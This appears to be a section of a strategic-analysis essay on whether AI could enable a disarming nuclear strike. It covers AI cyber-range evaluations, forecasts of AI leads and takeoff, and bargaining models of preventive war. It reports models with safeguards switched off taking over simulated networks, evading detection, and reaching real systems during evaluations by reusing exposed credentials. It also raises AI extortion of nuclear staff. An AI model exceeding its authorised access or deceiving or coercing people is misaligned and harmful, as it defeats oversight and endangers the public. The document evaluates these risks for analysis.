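The best public evidence comes from *cyber ranges*, simulated networks that an AI model has to explore and take over without human help. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish The Last Ones, a 32-step attack on a simulated company network that would take human experts about 20 hours. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average, according to the AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. The institute, a British government body that tests advanced models, included no active defenders and did not penalize the model for actions that would have set off alarms. It therefore concluded only that the model could attack small, weakly defended networks that it had already been given access to. Mythos Preview failed on a second range, Cooling Tower, which simulates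 an industrial control system. A newer version of the model completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*.

By December the AI Security Institute had a much harder range, a simulated company network with stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. Its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke into the network in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the security firm SpecterOps helped build the range and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. The five hours in that title refers to the fastest run. GPT-6.2 Astra's median was 15.4 hours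 and $168, against 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

*Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (Thesis9, 2026) describes several conditions that favoured the models. The institute had switched off the safeguards that normally make the models refuse or limit help with hacking. The range had automated security controls, but no security team was monitoring it and responding to attacks. A setup error also gave the models more access to internal systems than the institute intended, so although they had no login credentials, they effectively started as intruders with a foothold in the network. Other conditions were less favourable. The models had no internet access, and the network was smaller than most companies' networks, with no cloud systems or real users, so there was less to search but there were also fewer ways in. The institute calls the result "a floor, not a ceiling", because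 a pass shows what a model can do in one environment but gives little indication of its upper limit.

A model that succeeds in twelve out of twelve attempts could also still have a substantial failure rate. A model with a true success rate of 78 percent would have about a one in 20 chance of succeeding twelve times in a row. That rate would be very useful to a criminal or a spy, but it is far below what a disarming strike would need.

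Results are more mixed in tests on real products. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the model tried to find unknown flaws in real software and hardware. It solved 63 percent of the "Easy" challenges, 30 percent of the "Medium" ones, 39 percent of the "Hard" ones and none of the "Elite" ones. These grades are a poor guide to how difficult a challenge is for AI, since GPT-5.6 Sol did slightly better on Hard challenges (17 percent) than on Easy ones (14 percent). Irregular also set 22 narrower tasks, some on evading detection, and GPT-6 Astra solved 20 of them at least once. This is some evidence that models can evade detection in short exercises, but nobody has published a test in which a model had to stay hidden for weeks from people looking for it.

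All this makes the first claim quite plausible, at least for attacks on ordinary companies and infrastructure. The second is plausible for a limited time, since armed forces use better-protected networks but also depend on much civilian equipment. The third has much less support.

### From a company network to a launch order

States can *air-gap* their most sensitive networks, keeping them physically disconnected from all others. Fearon, in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, offers this as the obvious defense against an AI that hacks into NC3. An air gap makes it hard to get a first foothold, and the models at Zero Energy began with something close to one because of the setup error. GPT-6.2 Astra also spent hours forming hypotheses, running experiments and building its own tools, and it could see the result of each step before it chose the next. An air gap would deprive an attacker's AI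 of most of that feedback, so the attacker would have to prepare everything in advance or get a capable AI system inside the network.

Backup channels are a second obstacle. Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that nuclear powers use several networks, with different frequencies and software, where they use digital technology at all. Suppose the rival has five independent ways to send a launch order to its submarine, and the holder has a 90 percent chance of blocking each. The holder's chance of blocking all five is 0.9⁵, or 59 percent, so the order has a 41 percent chance of getting through. The extra channels protect the rival less if they are alike. If all five ran the same flawed software, finding the flaw might let the holder block them all, and its chance of doing so would return to 90 percent.

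The effects of cyberattacks also wear off. The political scientist Jon Lindsay makes this point about Stuxnet, the malware that damaged centrifuges at an Iranian uranium enrichment plant, and Schneider (2026), in *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability*, lists it among the reasons that cyber operations have rarely made crises more violent. How much it matters depends on the target. Leaders have so little time to launch on warning that delaying the rival's decision by another 15 minutes might be enough for a strike to hit 100 missiles still in their silos. Winter-Levy similarly suggests that a cyberattack could gain time for the rest of a disarming strike. But a submarine can stay submerged for months. To prevent it from retaliating, the holder would have to keep the rival's communications down for that long, or sink the submarine before the rival repaired them.

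Even permanently cutting a rival's leaders off from their nuclear forces might not prevent retaliation. British submarines carry a sealed "letter of last resort" from the prime minister, which may instruct the commander to retaliate. The commander opens it after concluding that a nuclear strike has destroyed the country. During the Cold War the Soviet Union had Perimeter, also known as Dead Hand, which Winter-Levy describes as a system designed to trigger retaliation automatically if it judged that the national command authority had been destroyed. If the holder cut every link between the rival's leaders and their forces, it might produce some of the same signs as a strike that had killed the leaders, and so trigger the retaliation it wanted to prevent. The holder could try to corrupt the backup as well, but it would then have to penetrate another secret system.

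The holder also has no way to rehearse on the real target. Winter-Levy notes that a trial run against another state's NC3 might look like the start of a first strike, so the attacker would have to practise on a model of the network, whose accuracy would be limited by what the attacker knew about a system the rival keeps secret. The attacker would probably also need to keep its access until the day of the attack, and every extra month would give the rival another chance to find the intruder. The Astra models could fail repeatedly in an unwatched network with little consequence, but one failed attempt against NC3 might close the attacker's way in or start a crisis.

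### People, suppliers and lost confidence

People who work behind an air gap can still be manipulated. Fearon considers an AI that could identify the right people in an NC3 system and brainwash or extort them, and perhaps do the same to a country's leaders. He is "not sure what could be done in that case", but doubts that nuclear weapons would then be among a country's five biggest problems. This is a fair response to mass brainwashing, but too quick a dismissal of ordinary blackmail and bribery, which intelligence services used long before AI. Still, to stop all retaliation this way, the holder would need a traitor in nearly every place from which a weapon could be launched.

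Attackers could also get in through suppliers. If a navy fits the same parts and software to every submarine, one compromised supplier could weaken the whole fleet at once. Stuxnet reached machines with no internet connection, probably on portable drives and through contractors, so isolation doesn't always prevent such attacks. Carelessness also helps attackers. According to Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security evaluations in the summer of 2026, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed credentials.

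A cyberattack could also be dangerous without taking control of any system. Schneider argues that the most dangerous attacks destroy trust in data. If officers stop trusting their warning screens, they may dismiss a real attack or act on a false alarm. Schneider says the danger also depends on how the network is laid out. A network with a few large hubs is fast and easy to control, but losing one hub can bring down the rest. A network with many small nodes and several paths between them survives damage better, but it costs more and works more slowly. It also matters whether nuclear forces share their networks with conventional forces.

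| | A few large hubs | Many small nodes and paths |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear and conventional networks mixed | Highest chance of *inadvertent* nuclear use, growing out of a conventional war | Highest chance of *accidental* use |
| Nuclear network separate | Highest chance of *deliberate* use | Most resistant to cyberattack, but slowest and most expensive |

These hypotheses come from network theory and have not been tested in a nuclear crisis, but they connect the second claim to the third. James Acton, a nuclear security expert whom Schneider cites, warns that in a war with China or Russia each side would have strong reasons to attack communications that serve both conventional and nuclear forces. A holder that attacked these systems only to blind its rival's fleet could convince the rival that its nuclear deterrent was the next target.

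### The same tools in defenders' hands

A network's owner can use a model that finds ways into the network to learn what to repair. During a two-week exercise, staff at the AI Security Institute used several models to look for flaws in a staging copy of their own research platform, and found one that would have let attackers impersonate other users. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that the Linux kernel project patched more than a thousand vulnerabilities in one month.

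Attackers may still gain more at first. Dave Chismon of the National Cyber Security Centre argued in September that defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can. At that point nobody had seen a rise in attacks to match the rise in patches. But *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that by late November the centre had observed "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks. None of the weaknesses they exploited was new, so the attacks mostly hit organisations that had neglected basic security.

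NC3 differs from a typical company in ways that help the defender. Its owner can run AI on the real network and its full design documents, while the attacker must guess at both. But the rival in the invented case is a year behind in AI. GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July, never solved Zero Energy, and GPT-6.2 Astra solved it every time in November. The institute acknowledges that Sol might have succeeded with more time or different prompting. Even so, a rival that checked its network with last year's model could miss flaws that the holder's model would find.

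### Doubt about hidden intrusions

Neither side can be sure what the other has done, since a search that finds no intruder may have missed one. AI makes this uncertainty worse. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) points out that a rival's AI capabilities are much harder to estimate than its ships and warheads, which can be counted.

Scholars disagree about what a state would do if it stopped trusting its NC3. In Schneider's survey of the literature, one group expects the state to use its weapons early, before it loses control of them. North Korea, whose 2022 nuclear law threatens preemptive use if a fatal attack on its strategic targets seems imminent, might do so with little provocation. The other group points to past cases, war games and survey experiments in which cyber operations were not associated with more violent crises. This evidence is reassuring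 about cyber conflict in general, but most of it comes from operations that did not threaten a nuclear deterrent.

Both groups could be right. An attacker who doubts that the malware will work has a reason to hold back, but a defender who doubts that the launch order will arrive has a reason to act sooner, or to hand more of the decision to local commanders or machines.

The need for secrecy also makes a cyber capability a poor tool for threats. A state can show its rival a constellation of interceptors, but if it proves that it has broken into the rival's nuclear command, control and communications systems, the rival will look for the flaw and repair it. If the state keeps the breach secret, the rival will go on trusting its deterrent. The two could then enter a crisis in which neither sees a reason to back down, because the first state is convinced that the rival's missiles won't launch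 and the rival is convinced that they will.

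## Estimating how large the lead is and how long it lasts

The holder in the invented case has AI systems a year ahead of its rival's. That year could be worth anything from a few months of better hacking to lasting military superiority, depending on how much of it survives the step from software to weapons. A forecaster has to keep three leads apart:

- The *model lead* is the time until the rival builds or obtains an AI system as good as the holder's present one.
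- The *design lead* is the time until the rival has designs as good as those the holder's AI has produced, say for an interceptor or a submarine detector.
- The *fielded lead* is the time until the rival's trained units have comparable weapons, or a working defence against the holder's.

Public data exist mainly for the model lead, and they are indirect.

### How far behind the followers are

Most measurements compare closed models, which run only on their developers' terms, with *open-weight* models, which anyone can download. The best closed models are American and the best open-weight models are Chinese, so the comparison gives a rough estimate of the gap between the two countries. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) calculated that on December 3 the leading open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, matched a score that Anthropic's Claude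 Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind.

These figures depend on the day of measurement. Kimi was 64 days behind when Moonshot released the weights on November 4. The lag has grown by a day every day since then because no better open-weight model has come out, and it will drop when one does. An average is steadier. The research group Epoch AI puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months on its index of general capability.

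The lag also depends on the skill. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, from October, reports a longer gap in hacking ability than Epoch's general average. The AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July, puts the gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. The Chinese model GLM-5.2 matched closed models four months older on short tasks that test a single skill, but on a long simulated attack it got only as far as a model nearly seven months older. The institute treats the long attacks as weaker evidence because it has few of them, but they are closer to what an army or spy agency would want.

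Public tests probably make followers look closer to the leader than they are. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks and finds that open models lag by four to six months on those with public data and by eight to ten months on those with private data. Developers can train for a public test, on purpose or by accident, so the private figure is likely more accurate.

All these studies compare models that outsiders can use. Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, and a government could keep its best system secret for much longer. It seems reasonable to assume that American models are three months to a year ahead of Chinese ones today. Other nuclear powers are further behind, unless they download the Chinese models.

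Months of lead can also be expressed as computing power. Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated that algorithmic progress makes AI training about six times as efficient each year. A developer can then reach a fixed level of capability with a sixth of the computation it needed a year before. If better algorithms explain the whole lead, *t* months are worth a factor of 6^(*t*/12):

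- 3 months: 6^0.25, or about 1.6 times
- 7 months: 6^0.58, or about 2.8 times
- 12 months: 6 times

A rival three months behind could therefore match the holder's current model by using 1.6 times as much computation for training, which a rich state might manage. A rival a year behind would need six times as much. China is badly placed to make up the difference this way. According to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, 72 percent of the world's AI computing capacity since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China. Even with identical models and equally efficient software, the United States could run about seven copies for every Chinese one.

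Private companies own most of the chips behind that advantage and use them to serve customers. *AI and International Security*, a paper from OpenAI (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), proposes measuring how long a government would need to redirect the country's computing power to a national purpose. A state with fewer chips but tighter control of them might do better in a short crisis than the seven-to-one ratio suggests.

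### How a small lead could grow

Bostrom's argument in *Superintelligence* depends on *takeoff speed*, the time AI takes to go from roughly human ability to far beyond it. If takeoff lasts a few weeks and the nearest competitor is three months behind, the leader finishes before anyone else starts. If it lasts decades, many projects go through it at the same time. In his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner applied similar reasoning to the United States and China and argued that even a small initial lead could become decisive.

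The lead could grow through AI that does AI research. Better models find better algorithms, which produce still better models, in a cycle called an *intelligence explosion*. Rendall and colleagues add that AI could improve chips and the factories that make them. IAPS points out that a leader far enough ahead could use its AI to interfere with rivals' AI projects, which would lengthen the lead further.

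AI has probably begun to speed up its own development. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. A Chinese news article, 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), gives the main results. Since October 2025 the combined test score of Anthropic's models has risen about 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other assumptions about the difficulty of the questions gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI now accounts for about 80 percent of the extra speed. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, converted this into an AI-driven acceleration of 1.7 times, which is about 1 plus 80 percent of the extra 0.9.

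The estimate deserves weight because METR saw data that outsiders cannot see. But it covers one company, and most of the tests have clear goals and answers that a computer can check. The public version also omits the evidence for METR's view that growth in training computation does not explain the change.

If the estimate is right, whether the lead grows depends on the rival. If the rival stays at the old pace while the holder moves at 1.7 times that pace, a three-month lead becomes 3 + 0.7 × 12 = 11.4 months of ordinary progress after a year. If the rival goes through the same acceleration three months later, it stays three months behind on the calendar, but the gap in progress still grows. Three months equals about five months of ordinary progress at 1.7 times the old pace, and two and a half years at ten times.

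Rendall and colleagues quote William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, who think a tenfold speed-up, or a century of technological progress in a decade, is likely if developers keep scaling AI without agreeing to slow down. A rival that never fell more than three months behind could therefore still face a dangerous gap in ability for as long as the fast period lasted. The rival would close most of that gap about three months after the holder's progress slowed.

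The outcome of a moderate takeoff is harder to predict. In *AI 2027*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in 2025, AI goes from fully automating coding to superintelligence within one year. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that real progress had run at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace, a figure they later raised to about 75 percent. At 65 percent, the same takeoff would last from late 2027 to mid-2029. A rival three months behind would be far into its own takeoff when the holder finished, so Bostrom's lone front-runner would emerge only if the takeoff were much faster or the rival much slower.

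### When superintelligence might arrive

Forecasts have changed sharply this autumn. Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project now all expect that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down substantially. Their simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. A fuller model, adjusted to fit METR's estimate, gave a median of February 2027.

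Less than three months earlier, the most aggressive version of that model had put the chance of such an acceleration by November at under 4 percent. The forecasters were right to update after so large a surprise, but a model that was just wrong by that much is unreliable for predicting a date a few months away. Its makers have also erred in the other direction, since *AI 2027* predicted faster progress in 2025 than actually occurred.

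*AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) records a discussion between Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project and Ege Erdil, a more cautious researcher. Patel expects superintelligence by 2030, as he explains in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*. The researcher Paul Christiano has given one of the most alarming short-term estimates, reported in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

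| Forecaster | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano | Superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government | 1 in 3 within a year, with no slowdown |
| Lifland and colleagues | AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Kokotajlo | Intelligence explosion producing AI better than any human expert | Over 50% before 2029 |
| Erdil | The same | About 20% before 2029 |
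| Patel | Superintelligence | By 2030 |
| Erdil | Full automation | Median of 2040 |

In a 2023 survey that Rendall and colleagues cite, 2,778 AI experts gave a 50% chance that AI would outperform humans at nearly all tasks by 2047. Few people who follow the subject closely would now choose a date that late for cognitive work.

The rows describe different events, and some matter more for weapons than others. AI that beats top experts at desk work would mostly help with designs. Full automation, if the phrase means what it seems to, would also cover factories, shipyards and launch sites. Someone could consistently accept Kokotajlo's date for the first and Erdil's for the second, and so expect more than a decade in which AI produced brilliant designs but ordinary production lines still had to build them. The forecasts that attract most attention are therefore about the start of the process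 rather than when a state could disarm a rival.

### One economy that outgrows the others

A holder might also win without a sudden breakthrough in weapons, by growing so rich that its rivals could not compete. IAPS outlines a sequence of economic, then industrial, and eventually military advantage. Pruet and colleagues cite economic modelling by Epoch AI in which world productivity doubles in three years. That result assumes that AGI needs a training run only 2,500 times as large as the biggest so far.

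An economy that doubles in three years grows about 26 percent a year. If only the holder grew this fast, and a rival of the same initial size kept growing at 3 percent, then after nine years the holder's economy would be eight times its original size and the rival's 1.3 times, a ratio of about six to one. At constant prices, a missile shield that initially cost a tenth of the holder's annual output would then cost just over 1 percent of it.

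The result is very different if the technology spreads. A rival that began the same growth one year later would fall about 18 percent behind in that year and then stay there, because both economies would be growing at the same rate. A short lag produces a huge gap only if growth keeps accelerating. A rival one year behind on the same path would be half the holder's size once economies doubled every year, and a sixteenth once they doubled every three months.

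Growth on that scale needs power stations, mines and machines as well as software, as Rendall and colleagues also caution. Pruet and colleagues warn that a government could also spend too much on the wrong kind of AI and end up weaker. A rival would see the economic boom years before it became a military threat, and would still have its nuclear weapons throughout. I find this route more believable than a sudden wonder weapon as a way to overtake a declining state, but much too slow to rely on against one that is also growing.

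### Theft, imitation and rediscovery

The quickest way to close a model lead is to steal the model. Lifland and colleagues think that if an American company soon trains an AI that can replace its best researchers, China will probably be able to steal the training recipe and perhaps the weights (the numbers that make up the finished model). Rendall and colleagues cite other analysts who expect espionage to make any advantage short-lived.

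A rival that steals the holder's model weights has an equally good model only until the holder builds its next one, unless the rival steals that too. Stealing the training recipe would also help the rival train successors of its own. Either way, the rival still needs computing power to run the models, and IAPS raises the possibility that China would be uncompetitive even with the same models because it has less computing power. Theft would hurt the holder most in tasks that need only a few copies of a model, such as finding flaws in software, and least in tasks that need millions of copies working at once.

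A follower can also use *distillation*, training a model on a stronger model's outputs. Some American critics attribute most of China's progress to it. In *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？*, the Chinese columnist 佘 (2026) objects that Kimi K3.1 Pro improved on its predecessor after American companies had strengthened their defences against distillation. Moonshot, which develops Kimi, attributes the earlier K3's gains to its own changes in model architecture. These points count against the claim that Chinese laboratories can only copy, but they are not strong evidence, because outsiders don't know how well the defences worked and Moonshot has an obvious interest in crediting its own work.

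Imitators may also catch up faster in some capabilities than in others. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* found K3 significantly weaker at hacking than the newest frontier models, although K3 had narrowed the gap in general capabilities to about four months.

A weapon design can stop being secret without any spying. Pruet and colleagues recall that GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, discovered public-key cryptography and kept it secret for years until outsiders described it independently. A rival's AI might work out a weapon design from physics and published research, and the holder would get no warning that the design was no longer secret.

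A follower also doesn't need the best model for every purpose. Bogaart and colleagues report that GLM 5.3, an open-weight model, built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each by studying fixes that had not yet reached users. A state half a year behind in AI could build attacks the same way.

### From a better model to a fielded weapon

A sixfold advantage in training efficiency does not make an army six times as strong, or even a model six times as good at designing weapons. Pruet and colleagues distinguish AI whose abilities improve gently as resources increase from AI whose abilities jump, and they also describe "spiky" AI, which is extraordinary in a few narrow areas. Their example of a jump involves a military planner facing a trap, such as a tempting change to supply routes that turns out badly only ten moves later. A planner that looks eleven moves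 ahead avoids the trap that catches one looking nine ahead. A small lead could matter enormously at such a threshold and hardly at all elsewhere.

The state then has to test, fund and manufacture the better designs and train its forces to use them. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, told Pruet and colleagues that AI's military impact depends mainly on "the assimilation process", and compared an unprepared military to a guest at a feast whose jaw is wired shut. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, similarly argues that the wider economy takes time to adapt to AI, but makes an exception for the possibility that self-improving AI breaks the trend.

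War itself would also slow an AI-equipped force. Weisiger (2025), in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, expects a newly deployed military AI to have blind spots that a motivated enemy would find. In Ukraine, both sides answered drones with jamming and netting. Enemies also concentrate their fire on whatever gives the other side an advantage, so the force's strength would depend on how fast factories could replace its constant losses. Weisiger concludes that first-mover advantages are smaller than people expect. The argument is strongest for a long conventional war between advanced armies and weaker for a single surprise attack, which leaves no time to adapt.

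Large hardware programmes take much longer than any lag in the benchmark data. The US government allows three years for Golden Dome, and Pimpale expects a breakout to take two to five years. To put 100,000 interceptors into orbit in three years, a state would have to launch about 91 every day. Submarine programmes take even longer. Pruet and colleagues imagine AI that speeds up undersea sensing research tenfold from 2030, so that the field makes a century of progress by 2040. At that point, the last of the US Navy's 12 planned Columbia-class submarines would not yet have made its first deployment, but sensing science would already be fifty years past the level otherwise expected when that submarine retires.

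This is a good reason to worry about submarines designed today. But it describes the state of science, and an enemy would still have to manufacture the new sensors, spread them through the oceans and keep them working.

Suppose the rival gets a model as good as the one the holder used *L* months after the holder did, and immediately starts work on a countermeasure. Suppose also that both sides take equally long to turn a model into a design. The holder then needs *B* months to build its weapon, and the rival needs *C* months to build the countermeasure, so the weapon goes unanswered for *L* + *C* − *B* months. The numbers below are illustrative, except for the 36 months taken from Golden Dome.

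| Weapon and countermeasure | *L* | *B* | *C* | Months without an answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack, against network repairs | 12 | 1 | 2 | 13 |
| The same, if the rival steals the model after a month | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Orbital interceptors, against decoys | 12 | 36 | 12 | None; the decoys are ready a year early |
| Orbital interceptors, against a new type of submarine | 12 | 36 | 72 | 48 |
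| Orbital interceptors from automated factories, against decoys | 12 | 9 | 12 | 15 |

The same one-year model lead can give the holder anything from four years of freedom to none. Cyberweapons preserve most of the lead because they need little manufacturing, though theft can wipe it out. For interceptors, the length of the lead matters less than the rival's choice of countermeasure. A rival that can rely on decoys is in a much better position than one that needs a new submarine. Automated factories would favour the holder, but *B* has to include the time needed to build them.

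The calculation leaves out some important possibilities. A rival can shorten the window by starting early on countermeasures that need no advanced AI. The window stays open if the rival fails to notice the weapon or chooses a countermeasure that doesn't work.

A lead on benchmarks is often mistaken for a lead in weapons. Kimi's 93-day lag does not mean that China's armed forces are 93 days behind America's, or that they would catch up in 93 days if American AI stood still. A state could also match the holder's models exactly and still trail by a decade in quiet submarines, satellites or trained crews. The American atomic monopoly, which was a lead in a weapon that already existed, lasted four years. Counting interceptors in orbit, underwater drones at sea and units that have trained with them would give better evidence of a lead in fielded weapons.

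## Predicting how rivals respond before the capability is ready

A rival that sees the holder pulling ahead still has working nuclear forces, and perhaps several years before they are in danger. It has four main options:

- *Follow and steal.* Copy the holder's AI and try to keep the gap small.
- *Enlarge the arsenal.* Build more warheads, launchers, submarines or decoys.
- *Raise the alert level.* Keep forces ready to fire at short notice, or let machines take over part of the launch decision.
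- *Attack.* Damage the holder's AI programme, or go to war, before the capability is ready.

A government can combine these responses. Copying and building take years to produce results, but leaders can order a higher alert or an attack within days, so their choice depends heavily on when they start to worry.

### Catching up and building more weapons

Following, or letting the leader build the technology first and then copying it, is the least demanding response and commits a government to nothing. Karl Mueller, in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, suggests that China's leaders might be content to let the United States reach AGI first if they expected to make better use of it. An attack would then destroy the research they hoped to copy. They might also doubt that Washington could control an AGI built by a private American laboratory. IAPS adds that if the rival can keep up by stealing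 model weights, there may be no decisive advantage to prevent.

The follower may find out too late that the gap is growing. According to IAPS, influential people in China seem more sceptical than those in the United States that language models can be scaled up to superintelligence. If they are wrong, China could spend the critical years on other designs and be taken by surprise.

A larger arsenal gives the rival some protection against that mistake. In the invented case, a strike that destroys 95 percent of the rival's warheads leaves 15 out of 300, or 30 out of 600. The rival needs no new technology to expand its arsenal, and the extra warheads do not make an accidental launch much more likely if it keeps them under the same controls. But it has to keep paying for them. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, points out that a state may prefer war if deterring an attack forever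 would be a greater burden than trying to eliminate the threat. War against a nuclear-armed holder would be so destructive that a rival under financial strain would more likely look for a cheaper way to protect its forces.

### Higher alert and automated launch

Changing how existing forces operate is cheaper and faster than building new ones. If the rival adopts a policy of launching on warning, the holder can no longer count on destroying a hundred missiles in their silos. If the rival keeps its mobile launchers dispersed and three submarines at sea all year, the holder has to find 175 hidden warheads instead of 25. Doing so wears out the rival's crews and machinery faster.

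More worryingly, the rival might automate its early warning or launch decisions. Horowitz argues in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* that states with little confidence in their second strike are more likely to take this risk. Automation offers speed and endurance but may be unreliable. A state that expects to lose its forces before its leaders can decide anything may accept that tradeoff, but there is little reason to do so if it trusts its submarines. Horowitz names North Korea and perhaps Pakistan as states that might be tempted.

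One of Horowitz's examples fits this prediction poorly. Russia has one of the two largest nuclear arsenals, but it has shown interest in uncrewed nuclear-armed submarines and bombers. Horowitz attributes this interest to Russia's perceived weakness in conventional forces, which is a different cause from doubt about its second strike. Both causes would apply to a rival falling behind in AI.

In 1983 the Soviet early-warning system signaled an American attack. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on watch, judged that the alarm was false and reported a malfunction. An automated system would have had no one to make that judgment, and its designers would have had to train it on simulated attacks because there are no real ones. Keeping a person in charge is only a partial safeguard. In an experiment that Horowitz cites, people who had a very reliable but imperfect automated aid did worse on a monitoring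 task than people without one. They missed events that the aid failed to flag, and followed its advice even when other, fully reliable indicators contradicted it.

Rivals who feared the holder would find the next false alarm more convincing. Suppose a warning system detects every real attack and gives one false alarm every 20 years on average. If the real chance of an attack is 1 in 1,000 each year, only about 2 percent of alarms are genuine. If leaders come to believe that the chance is 1 in 50, they should give the same alarm a 29 percent chance of being genuine. An officer in Petrov's position would find that alarm much harder to dismiss.

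There are also good reasons to expect states to keep humans in control of nuclear launch. Armed forces want weapons that work, and leaders want to decide for themselves whether to start a nuclear war. The United States promised in its 2022 nuclear policy review to keep a human in the loop, and Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in November 2024 that humans should control nuclear weapons. AI that recognised a launch sooner could also give leaders more time to think. Rendall and colleagues doubt that every nuclear power would keep such promises, and expect automated launch to appeal most to weaker states that are losing ground.

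Higher alert can reduce the temptation to strike first, but it also makes war by mistake more likely. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), Fearon works out when that temptation rules out peace. If one side's chance of winning is *f* when it attacks first and *s* when it is attacked, no peaceful settlement can hold once *f* − *s* exceeds the two sides' combined costs of war. Launch on warning reduces *f* because a surprise attack would hit empty silos, but it leaves only minutes to decide whether a warning is real. Hiding more launchers also reduces *f*, without that time pressure. Fearon doubts that first-strike advantages often cause wars by themselves. Even in July 1914, Europe's leaders did not reason that one side was bound to attack no matter what they agreed.

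### Why an attack could be rational

War destroys things that both sides value, so some agreement should always leave both better off than fighting. Fearon's article explains why states sometimes fail to reach one. One reason is that governments hide their strength and exaggerate their resolve. Another is the commitment problem, which can cause war even if both governments know everything about each other and neither wants to fight.

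Suppose everything the holder and the rival could fight over is worth 1 in total. The rival would win a war today with probability *p*, and a war next year or later with probability *p*′. Fighting would lose the rival *c*, measured on the same scale. The rival gives the coming year a weight of 1 − *δ* and all later years together a weight of *δ*.

If the rival attacks now, it can expect *p* − *c*. If it waits, the most the holder can do to keep the peace this year is to concede everything, which is worth 1 − *δ* to the rival. From next year the holder is stronger and has no reason to offer more than the rival could get by fighting. That is *p*′ − *c*, or nothing at all if the rival would lose more by fighting than it could hope to gain. Attack therefore pays when

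*p* − *c* > (1 − *δ*) + *δ* · max(0, *p*′ − *c*).

Suppose the rival has an even chance of winning today but only a 10 percent chance next year, with *δ* = 0.9. Waiting is worth 0.1. If war would do the rival little harm (*c* = 0.1), attacking is worth 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4, so the rival attacks. If nuclear retaliation raises *c* to 0.6, attacking is worth −0.1, so the rival waits. The rival prefers to attack only when *c* is below 0.4.

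In this model, as Fearon stresses, the declining state fears the peace it will have to accept once the holder is stronger, even though the holder never plans to invade. German leaders in 1914 worried about Russia's growing army partly because a stronger Russia could push harder in the Balkans and unsettle Austria-Hungary, Germany's ally, without attacking either country. Russia might have wished to promise moderation, but everyone would have known that nothing could enforce it. Fearon thinks this fear made Germany more willing to risk war, though he does not think it caused the war by itself.

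Powell shows that the speed of the shift matters as well as its size. Bargaining breaks down when the power that shifts in one period exceeds the value that peace would save. If the rival's chance of winning falls by *Δ* and war destroys a fraction *d* of everything at stake, two patient states fight when *Δ*(1 − *d*) > *d*. If the chance falls by 0.4 in one step, they fight when war would destroy less than about 29 percent of the stakes. If the same fall comes in four equal steps, that threshold drops to about 9 percent, because the two sides can adjust their bargain after each step. An economy that slowly outgrows its rivals is therefore less likely to provoke a war than an AI breakthrough that produces the same change in a year.

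The two models also divide the benefits of peace differently. In Fearon's, the stronger holder keeps all of them, so it predicts war too readily. With the numbers above and a war that does little damage, the rival would attack if it expected its chance of winning to fall from 50 to 43 percent, but shifts of that size often happen without war. In Powell's version, the rival gets all the benefits of peace, so its chance has to fall to about 23 percent before it would gain by attacking. In both models, a fall to 10 percent is enough for the rival to attack.

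### What nuclear weapons change

The cost *c* depends heavily on how likely the rival thinks nuclear retaliation is. Suppose a conventional war would cost the rival 0.1 and a nuclear war 3, where 1 is the value of everything in dispute. The expected cost reaches 0.4 when the chance of nuclear war is just over 10 percent. If the chance is higher, even a rival certain to fall behind would do better to wait.

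This deterrent is weaker if a government values its own survival more than its cities. The model weights destruction relative to what is at stake, so a given amount deters a regime less if it thinks it is about to lose everything it cares about. Rendall and colleagues point out that the United States was prepared to risk nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis. They think states might take such a risk again to stop a rival from gaining a decisive advantage, especially if the rival's AI was visibly going through an intelligence explosion.

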